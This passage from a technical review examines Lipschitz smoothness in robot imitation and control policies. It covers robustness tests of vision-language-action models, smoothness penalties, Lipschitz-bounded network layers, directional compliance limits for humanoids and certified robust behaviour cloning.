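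A policy that outputs chunks of actions reacts to the state once per chunk instead of once per step. This makes its measured slope larger, because if two chunks of eight actions differ by the same amount at every step, the distance between them is $\sqrt8 \approx 2.8$ times the distance between single actions. But the system also has time to shrink errors between reactions. With $C = 1$ and $\rho = 0.8$, eight steps without feedback shrink a gap between states to 17 per cent of its size. A slope that would be dangerous if the policy reacted at every step may therefore be harmless when it reacts once per chunk.

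The controller beneath the policy can even change $L$ without changing how the robot moves. Suppose a joint at position $x$ should feel a force of $-50x$. The policy outputs a target $u$, and a controller of stiffness $K_p$ applies the force $K_p(u - x)$, leaving damping aside. The right policy is then

$$u = \left(1 - \frac{50}{K_p}\right)x.$$

The policy's Lipschitz constant is 0.5 at a stiffness of 100, 0 at a stiffness of 50 and 1 at a stiffness of 25. At a stiffness of 50, the policy's output doesn't depend on the state, and only the controller responds to it.

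One rough comparison is still possible, because the product $LG$ does not depend on the units of the state. An action error moves the next state by at most $C$ times its size, and $C$ is at most $G$, so the ratio can't exceed $LG$. The Lipschitz argument requires $LG$ below one half. If the ratios measure what Pan and colleagues intended, and each chunk counts as one action, $LG$ is at least 12 on Kitchen, far above that limit, so the guarantee doesn't apply. The policies still complete all four jobs in 90 to 96 per cent of runs. Something else must explain their success, such as responses that push in the right direction, which a bound on the size of the slope doesn't capture.

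### Moving the arm or the camera

For large policies, researchers more often change something in the scene and count successes. Most of these tests use *vision-language-action models*, networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's actions. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten of these models on altered versions of the simulated household tasks in the LIBERO benchmark. The table gives success rates in per cent for four of the ten.

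| Model | Unchanged | New starting pose | New camera view | New lighting | Image noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 4.1 | 1.1 | 4.4 | 19.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 37.2 | 59.7 | 85.8 | 76.7 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 6.6 | 15.8 | 79.6 | 79.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 50.3 | 4.3 | 59.1 | 25.3 |

Changing the arm's starting pose cut π0's success rate from 94.2 to 6.6 per cent. The best of the ten models had a success rate of 50.3 per cent under that change. A wrist camera helped when the main camera moved. OpenVLA-OFT, which has a wrist camera, succeeded in 59.7 per cent of those runs, compared with 16.8 per cent for a version without one.

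Newer models do much better on the same tests. *E0.5* (2026) reports success rates of 83.7 per cent with new starting poses, 84.4 per cent with new camera views and 88.8 per cent over all 10,030 altered tasks, with no training on the alterations. Other recent models handle some changes much worse than others. A model in *RoboSeed* (2026) succeeded in 96.8 per cent of unchanged tasks and 94.9 per cent with new lighting, but only 60.8 per cent with new starting poses. *ΔWAM* (2026) reaches 87.8 per cent overall but 60.9 per cent with new camera views. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a model that succeeds in 69.7 per cent of tasks overall but only 9.8 per cent with new camera views, and links this weakness to a policy that learns from positions on a grid of image patches.

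A policy can fail by responding too little to a change as well as too much, so these failures don't by themselves show that $L$ is large. Fei and colleagues found both kinds of problem. Success fell sharply when they moved the target object, apparently because the models had memorised its original position. When they changed the object named in the instruction, for example from a can of alphabet soup to tomato sauce, success dropped almost to zero because the models tended to repeat the original action. Making the policy smoother would not have helped there, because the models' actions already barely changed with the instruction.

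The pixel distance between two images is also a poor measure of how much the arm's motion should differ between them. Moving the camera changes almost every pixel but leaves the correct motion unchanged, while moving a small object changes few pixels but requires a different motion. A good policy's output therefore has to change little in some directions of image space and sharply in others. Neither a single smoothness constant for the whole image nor a success rate can capture this difference.

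Measuring the response to one physical quantity at a time avoids the problem. *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026) shifts the observed position of an object by 5 millimetres in each direction and records how the average of the next eight executed actions changes. For diffusion policies, both shifts use the same random starting noise, so that differences between samples aren't mistaken for a response to the object. The test excludes states where the action is close to its limit, because clipping would hide the policy's sensitivity.

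The aim is to compare a policy trained with noisy perception to one trained without. If $J^{\text{noisy}}$ and $J^{\text{clean}}$ are their Jacobians at the test states, the comparison is

$$\alpha = \frac{\sum J^{\text{noisy}} J^{\text{clean}}}{\sum (J^{\text{clean}})^2},$$

with the sums over all test states and matrix entries. A policy that moves 0.6 millimetres for every millimetre the object moves, where the clean policy moves 1, has $\alpha = 0.6$. An $\alpha$ near zero means that the policy has stopped responding to where the object appears to be. A policy that had simply failed to learn the task would give the same value, so the test also requires a minimum level of competence.

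## Training policies to be smooth

Developers can make a policy smooth by penalising sharp changes in its actions between nearby states during training, or by building a network that limits how sharply its actions can change. They may want steadier commands, less reaction to sensor noise, or imitation errors that spread less. A degree of smoothness that suits one of these purposes can be poor for another, though papers often treat them as a single benefit.

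### How gentle a policy can be

Consider the system

$$x_{t+1} = 1.5x_t + u_t,$$

where any deviation from zero grows by half at every step unless an action corrects it. Under a linear policy $u = kx$ the multiplier is $1.5 + k$, so deviations shrink only if $k$ lies between $-2.5$ and $-0.5$. No linear policy with $L$ below 0.5 can stabilise this system.

The same limit applies to nonlinear policies. At each step, the system multiplies the gap between two runs by 1.5, while the two actions differ by at most $L$ times the gap, so the gap grows by a factor of at least $1.5 - L$. If a developer caps $L$ at 0.4, no policy the learner can return will stabilise the system, however many demonstrations it has. In general, if a system multiplies deviations by $a > 1$ and one unit of action moves the state by $b$, a stabilising policy needs an $L$ above $(a-1)/b$.

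Above that minimum, the best slope depends on the goal. Suppose the policy acts on a noisy reading, $u = -s(x + \delta)$, where $\delta$ is a random error with standard deviation 1, drawn anew at each step. The first two numerical columns below are standard deviations, and the last is the largest deviation that action errors of size up to 1 can cause when the reading has no noise.

| Slope $s$ (equal to $L$) | Change in action per step | Deviation due to sensor noise | Deviation due to action errors |
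|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | unbounded | unbounded | unbounded |
| 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.38 | 10 |
| 0.83 | 1.8 | 1.12 | 3 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 1.15 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 4.6 | 1.50 | 1 |
| 2 | 9.4 | 2.31 | 2 |

Among the stable policies, the one with the smallest slope has the least jitter. Sensor noise does the least harm at a slope of about 0.83, because a policy with a smaller slope passes on less noise but also corrects deviations more slowly. Action errors do the least harm at a slope of 1.5, where the policy removes a deviation in one step. Lowering the slope from 1.5 to 0.6 cuts the jitter to a quarter but makes action errors ten times as harmful.

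### Penalties added to the training loss

A *gradient penalty* charges the policy for its slope at the states it visits. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Smooth Humanoid Locomotion through Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, used one to train walking robots by reinforcement learning. *DAMP* (2026), a later paper on humanoid walking, gives the formula as

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|\nabla_x \log \pi(u|x)\|^2\right],$$

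averaged over states and actions from the policy's own runs. For a Gaussian policy with one state component, one action component, mean $\mu(x)$ and fixed standard deviation $\sigma$, the gradient is $(u-\mu)\mu'(x)/\sigma^2$. Its average square over the random actions is $\mu'(x)^2/\sigma^2$. The penalty is therefore the squared slope relative to the policy's own noise, so training can also reduce it by making the policy noisier.

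A gradient penalty encourages a small $L$ but does not guarantee a bound on it. If the penalty is the mean squared slope over visited states, a policy with slope 10 at one per cent of those states and slope 0 elsewhere gets the same penalty as a policy with slope 1 everywhere. Slope at unvisited states does not affect the penalty.

Other penalties compare actions directly, which avoids computing derivatives with respect to the state. CAPS (Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness), which Mysore and colleagues introduced in 2021, has a temporal and a spatial term:

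$$\|\pi(x_t) - \pi(x_{t+1})\| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|\pi(x_t) - \pi(\tilde x_t)\|,$$

where $\tilde x_t$ is a random state drawn from a bell curve around $x_t$. *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that such penalties lower $L$ only implicitly and can over-smooth the policy. Its method, Grad-CAPS, instead penalises the second difference $u_{t+1} - 2u_t + u_{t-1}$, rescaled to depend less on the size of the actions. The sequences 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0, 0.1, 0, 0.1 both change by 0.1 per step, but the second differences are zero in the first and 0.2 in size in the second. A robot can thus speed up steadily without a penalty, while shaking is expensive.

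These terms also only encourage smoothness, and the temporal ones leave the slope sideways from the robot's path free.

### Limits built into the network

The limit is guaranteed only if it is built into the network. *Spectral normalisation* divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, so that no layer can increase the distance between two inputs. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2025) applies it to humanoids because policies trained in simulation often rely on abrupt torque changes that real motors cannot produce.

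Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, describe a general way to make a network $\gamma$-Lipschitz. They multiply the input by $\sqrt\gamma$, pass it through layers that are each 1-Lipschitz, and multiply the output by $\sqrt\gamma$. The bound holds for all values of the weights, so it holds throughout training.

Spectral normalisation is one way to make the layers 1-Lipschitz, but it may shrink distances in most directions, so the network's true constant can end up far below $\gamma$. *Orthogonal layers* use matrices with $W^\top W = I$ or $WW^\top = I$. To keep a square matrix orthogonal during training, one can adjust a matrix $S$ with $S^\top = -S$ and compute

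$$W = (I-S)(I+S)^{-1},$$

which is orthogonal for every such $S$. In two dimensions $W$ is always a rotation, so it preserves all distances.

*Sandwich layers* put the activation function $\phi$ between two matrices:

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sqrt2\,A^\top\Psi\,\phi\!\left(\sqrt2\,\Psi^{-1}Bh_{\text{in}} + b\right), \qquad AA^\top + BB^\top = I,$$

where $\Psi$ is a diagonal matrix of positive scales. Even with equal scales, the norms of the two outer matrices can multiply to 2, yet the layer never stretches distances, because $A$ and $B$ cannot both be large in the same direction. This leaves more freedom than limiting each matrix separately. Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024), in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, found that a tight bound combined with expressive layers gave much finer control over the balance between performance and robustness than spectral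 normalisation did.

These networks also have a finite $M$ if their activations are smooth. For orthogonal or spectrally normalised layers, Wei and colleagues bound the second derivative of each output by $\gamma^{3/2}$ times the number of hidden layers times the activation's largest second derivative. With three hidden layers and tanh activations, the bound is 2.3 for $\gamma = 1$ and 18.5 for $\gamma = 4$. An imitator built this way satisfies the part of the $M$-smoothness condition in derivative matching and noise injection that applies to the imitator. Wei and colleagues warn that a controller's $\gamma$ must be large enough to provide control authority, which requires $\gamma > 0.5$ in the example above.

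### One limit for every region

Suppose a system multiplies deviations by 1.5 near a balancing point and by 0.5 everywhere else. The policy needs a slope above 0.5 near that point but could be flat elsewhere. A global slope limit of 0.4 makes balancing impossible, while a limit of 1 permits balancing but also needless jitter elsewhere.

Kwak and Hwang aim to limit how much a policy's action changes within a neighbourhood of each state. An earlier method, L2C2, scales this neighbourhood by the distance to the next state. They object that both CAPS and L2C2 fill their neighbourhoods with synthetic states, which may not resemble any that the robot encounters. In their method, ASAP, a state's neighbours are the other states that could have followed the same previous state.

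ASAP adds a second output to the policy network, which predicts the next action from the previous state. One loss pulls this prediction towards the action the policy takes, and another pulls the action towards the prediction. The prediction cannot depend on which next state occurred, so it settles near the average action over the possible next states. Pulling each action towards that average makes the policy vary less across states that occur in practice. ASAP also includes the second-difference penalty from Grad-CAPS.

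Their most informative test kept that temporal penalty fixed and changed only the spatial one. The table shows results for two simulated walking bodies. The roughness score gives more weight to rapid oscillations in the actions.

| Training | Hopper return | Hopper roughness | Walker return | Walker roughness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 2,902 | 1.709 | 2,654 | 1.764 |
| Temporal penalty only | 2,963 | 0.241 | 2,659 | 0.541 |
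| With CAPS spatial penalty | 2,264 | 0.201 | 2,303 | 0.467 |
| With L2C2 spatial penalty | 2,925 | 0.227 | 2,500 | 0.519 |
| With ASAP spatial penalty | 2,691 | 0.179 | 3,128 | 0.345 |

The fixed neighbourhoods of CAPS reduced return the most on both bodies. This is only moderate evidence against using one global constant, because the standard deviations of the returns are mostly around 1,000. ASAP also lost some return on Hopper, which Kwak and Hwang attribute to too much smoothing where the body must react quickly.

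Most of the reduction in roughness came from the temporal penalty, so steady actions are weak evidence of a small $L$. In *LipsNet++*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2025) trace jitter to both noise in the observations and steepness in the policy. They combine a filter for the noise with a Lipschitz controller for the steepness.

### Different limits in different directions

A policy may also need to be sensitive to some changes in its input but not others. *Inner Product Regularization for Imitation Learning* gives the example of a robot that should ignore moving clutter but respond when its target object shifts. Reducing the policy's sensitivity to all changes weakens its response to the target as well as to the clutter.

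In 2024, Chen and colleagues trained humanoid policies with a single smoothness penalty for all directions. They added the penalty with a few lines of code and used their framework on several humanoids, including the Unitree H1 and two Fourier models. The robots recovered from pushes and walked over irregular ground.

He and Nakamura (2026), in *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, noticed that such a penalty has an odd effect on how soft a robot feels. The policy's outputs are target positions for a PD controller of stiffness $K_p$. If someone moves a joint slightly, it resists with an effective stiffness of

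$$K_{\text{eq}} = K_p(1 - \alpha J),$$

where $J$ is the policy's slope with respect to that joint's position and $\alpha$ scales its actions. He and Nakamura use $\alpha = 0.25$. With $J$ limited to 2 in size, the stiffness of a single joint can range from half to one and a half times $K_p$. As the limit approaches zero, the stiffness approaches $K_p$. A policy therefore needs a slope to make the robot softer than its controller, and a tight limit on $L$ prevents this. In their experiments a limit of 2 was already close to the minimum for stability.

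They instead let the designer set a maximum stiffness for each direction. For example, the robot's centre of mass may have a limit of 200 newtons per metre horizontally and 20,000 vertically. The geometry of the legs, which depends on which feet touch the ground, converts these limits into a matrix of joint stiffnesses, $K_{\max} = FF^\top$. Training then adds the penalty

$$\left(\max\{0,\ \|F^{-1}K_p(I-\alpha J)\| - 1\}\right)^2,$$

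where $J$ is now the matrix of slopes for all joints.

This is still a soft penalty, and its settings are not literal limits. For a single joint, the formula puts the threshold at the square root of $K_{\max}$, so a setting of 100 penalises any stiffness above 10. In a simulated test, He and Nakamura hung a load of 40 newtons on a hand with a limit of either 200 or 1,000 newtons per metre. The measured stiffness was about 1,000 with the higher limit and about 400 with the lower one, so the lower setting made the hand softer but still left it twice as stiff as the limit.

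They compared the policies on a simulated Unitree G1 following random walking commands. Compared with training without a Lipschitz penalty, a single limit reduced action jitter by 15 per cent, and the directional limits with the soft setting reduced it by 23 per cent. Energy use fell by about a third in both cases. However, jitter in the joint velocities rose by 4 per cent with the single limit and 21 per cent with the directional limits, so smoother actions did not make the robot move more smoothly. The baseline was weaker than usual, because He and Nakamura had removed its penalty for jittery actions and cut its rewards for gentle movement to a tenth.

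The tests on the real robot compared the directional limits only with that baseline. When the robot stepped on foam pads, its typical rate of rotation was 0.247 with the limits, about half the baseline's 0.472. After a 2.5-kilogram weight jerked one hand, the hand settled in 1.2 seconds instead of 2.4. These results show steadier commands and better handling of physical disturbances. They are not evidence about compounding error, because the policies learned to walk by reinforcement learning and had no expert actions to match.

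### Cloning an expert with unreliable sensors

Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*, apply a global limit to behaviour cloning. Each layer has a trainable bound $c_i > 0$, and the network rescales the layer's weights so that their norm equals $c_i$. The norm here is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. The product of the $c_i$ is therefore a guaranteed bound on how much any action component can change per unit change in the state. An additional loss,

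$$\lambda\max\left\{0,\ \textstyle\prod_i c_i - L_{\text{target}}\right\},$$

pushes this bound towards a chosen target. Training always yields a valid bound, but the loss only encourages it to reach the target.

The certificate covers a policy that sees a wrong state at every step, off by at most $\zeta$. An adversary may choose the errors. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$ and change by at most $L_r$ per unit of state or action, and the next state's distribution changes in total variation by at most $L_P$ per unit. A false reading changes the action by at most $L\zeta$. This changes the immediate reward by at most $L_rL\zeta$ and the later reward by at most $L_PL\zeta$ times its largest possible total, $\gamma R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is now the discount factor. Summing over all steps gives

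$$\text{loss of reward} \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(L_r + \frac{\gamma R_{\max}L_P}{1-\gamma}\right)L\zeta.$$

This compares the policy's performance with wrong readings to its own performance with correct ones. Errors in copying the expert come on top.

The bound is also hard to use. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and the other constants equal to 1, it is $10{,}000\,L\zeta$, while the total reward cannot exceed 100. At $\zeta = 0.03$, the value in most of the experiments, the bound is informative only if $L$ is below 0.33, but the experiments used targets for $L$ between 5 and 50. The condition on the dynamics fails in a deterministic simulator, because any two different next states are at total variation distance 1 and so no finite $L_P$ exists. The certificate therefore does not cover the deterministic simulations Wu and colleagues tested.

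Their measurements are more encouraging. They recorded 100 expert runs per task and trained each type of imitator with four random seeds. The table gives average rewards with clean readings and under the most harmful of three kinds of disturbance, with errors of up to 0.03 (0.10 for CartPole).

| Task | Target | Clean, plain cloning | Clean, with limit | Disturbed, plain cloning | Disturbed, with limit |
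|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 50 | 3,340 | 3,330 | 889 | 1,094 |
| Walker2D | 30 | 4,378 | 4,370 | 1,394 | 2,268 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5,399 | 5,313 | 2,348 | 3,548 |
| CartPole | 10 | 483 | 473 | 186 | 207 |

The limit raised the humanoid's worst-case reward by 51 per cent and lowered its reward with clean readings by less than 2 per cent. A rival method, which used an adversary to penalise local changes in the action, achieved a worst-case reward within about 5 per cent of plain cloning's. As Wu and colleagues tightened the limit, disturbances generally did less damage, but very tight limits also reduced performance with clean readings, and very loose ones had little effect.

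These experiments show robustness to sensor errors. With clean sensors, the limited policies earned slightly less reward than the plain ones, so there is no sign that the limit reduced the spread of imitation errors. There may have been little room for improvement, since the policies were trained on a hundred demonstrations and Wu and colleagues picked the training checkpoint with the best reward in test runs.

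### From a limit on L to a stable loop

The 2021 framework of Al Makdah and colleagues comes closer to guaranteeing that imitation errors don't spread. It extends the nearest-demonstration bound to the closed-loop system.

The algorithm picks random points in the region of interest, assigns each recorded action to the nearest point and joins points into a graph. It then chooses one action for each point to fit the recordings as closely as possible, while keeping the difference between actions at joined points to at most the cap times the distance between those points. This problem is convex, so the algorithm can find the best solution. However, the constraint applies only to joined points, while the theory assumes that the policy respects the cap everywhere.

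The finite-sample theorem bounds the probability that the demonstrations leave a large gap. In a simplified version, the interval from $-1$ to 1 is divided into 20 cells of width 0.1. The probability that $N$ random starting states miss at least one cell is at most $20 \times 0.95^N$, which is 12 per cent for $N = 100$ and 0.07 per cent for $N = 200$. If no cell is empty, every state is within 0.1 of a demonstration. With four state components, there are 2.56 million cells of the same diameter, and by the same calculation it takes about 50 million starting states to reduce the probability to 1 per cent.

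Now suppose the imitator's action error is at most $\varepsilon$ throughout the region, its Lipschitz constant is at most $L$ and sensor errors are at most $\zeta$. Its action differs from the expert's by at most $\varepsilon + L\zeta$. If the expert's loop shrinks gaps by a factor $q < 1$ per step, the deviation from the expert's run satisfies

$$d_t \le L_u\,\frac{1-q^t}{1-q}\,(\varepsilon + L\zeta),$$

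provided that the state stays in the region. In the system $x_{t+1} = 1.5x_t + u_t$ with the expert $u = -x$, $L_u = 1$ and $q = 0.5$, so the deviation never exceeds $2(\varepsilon + L\zeta)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, $L = 1$ and $\zeta = 0.1$, this is 0.3. The state also stays between $-1$ and 1, because one step takes it no further than $0.5 + 0.15$. Al Makdah and colleagues prove stability with a rate $q$ that they derive from the expert's cost function. They also show that the extra discounted cost is at most a term proportional to the largest action error plus a term proportional to its square.

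This limits the spread of imitation errors for a run of any length if the expert is stabilising and the demonstrations cover the whole region.

The simulations instead tested the trade-off between accuracy and sensitivity to sensor errors. With the tight cap, the vehicle tracked its path poorly, but sensor errors of up to 0.5 hardly changed its performance. The exact copy of the expert, like the expert itself, lost accuracy when the sensors were wrong. The wheeled robot showed the same pattern. For the vehicle, raising the cap narrowed the performance gap with the expert but increased the performance lost to sensor errors, until the cap reached the expert's own constant, after which neither changed.

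Their robustness measure compares a policy only with itself, which favours unresponsive policies. In the system $x_{t+1} = 1.5x_t + u_t$, the policy $u = 0$ ignores its sensor, so sensor errors have no effect on it, even though any nonzero state grows by half at each step. A low cap works for the vehicle because its deviations do not grow exponentially without control, so even a weak response can stabilise it.

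*Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (2026) penalises differences between the policy's outputs at neighbouring expert states. It finds that imitation errors then accumulate more slowly than linearly, whereas they accumulate linearly under plain behaviour cloning. That result must depend on more than the penalty. For the car whose demonstrations never leave the centre of the lane, no expert state has a neighbour to the side, so the penalty is zero for both $\hat\pi_A$ and $\hat\pi_B$.
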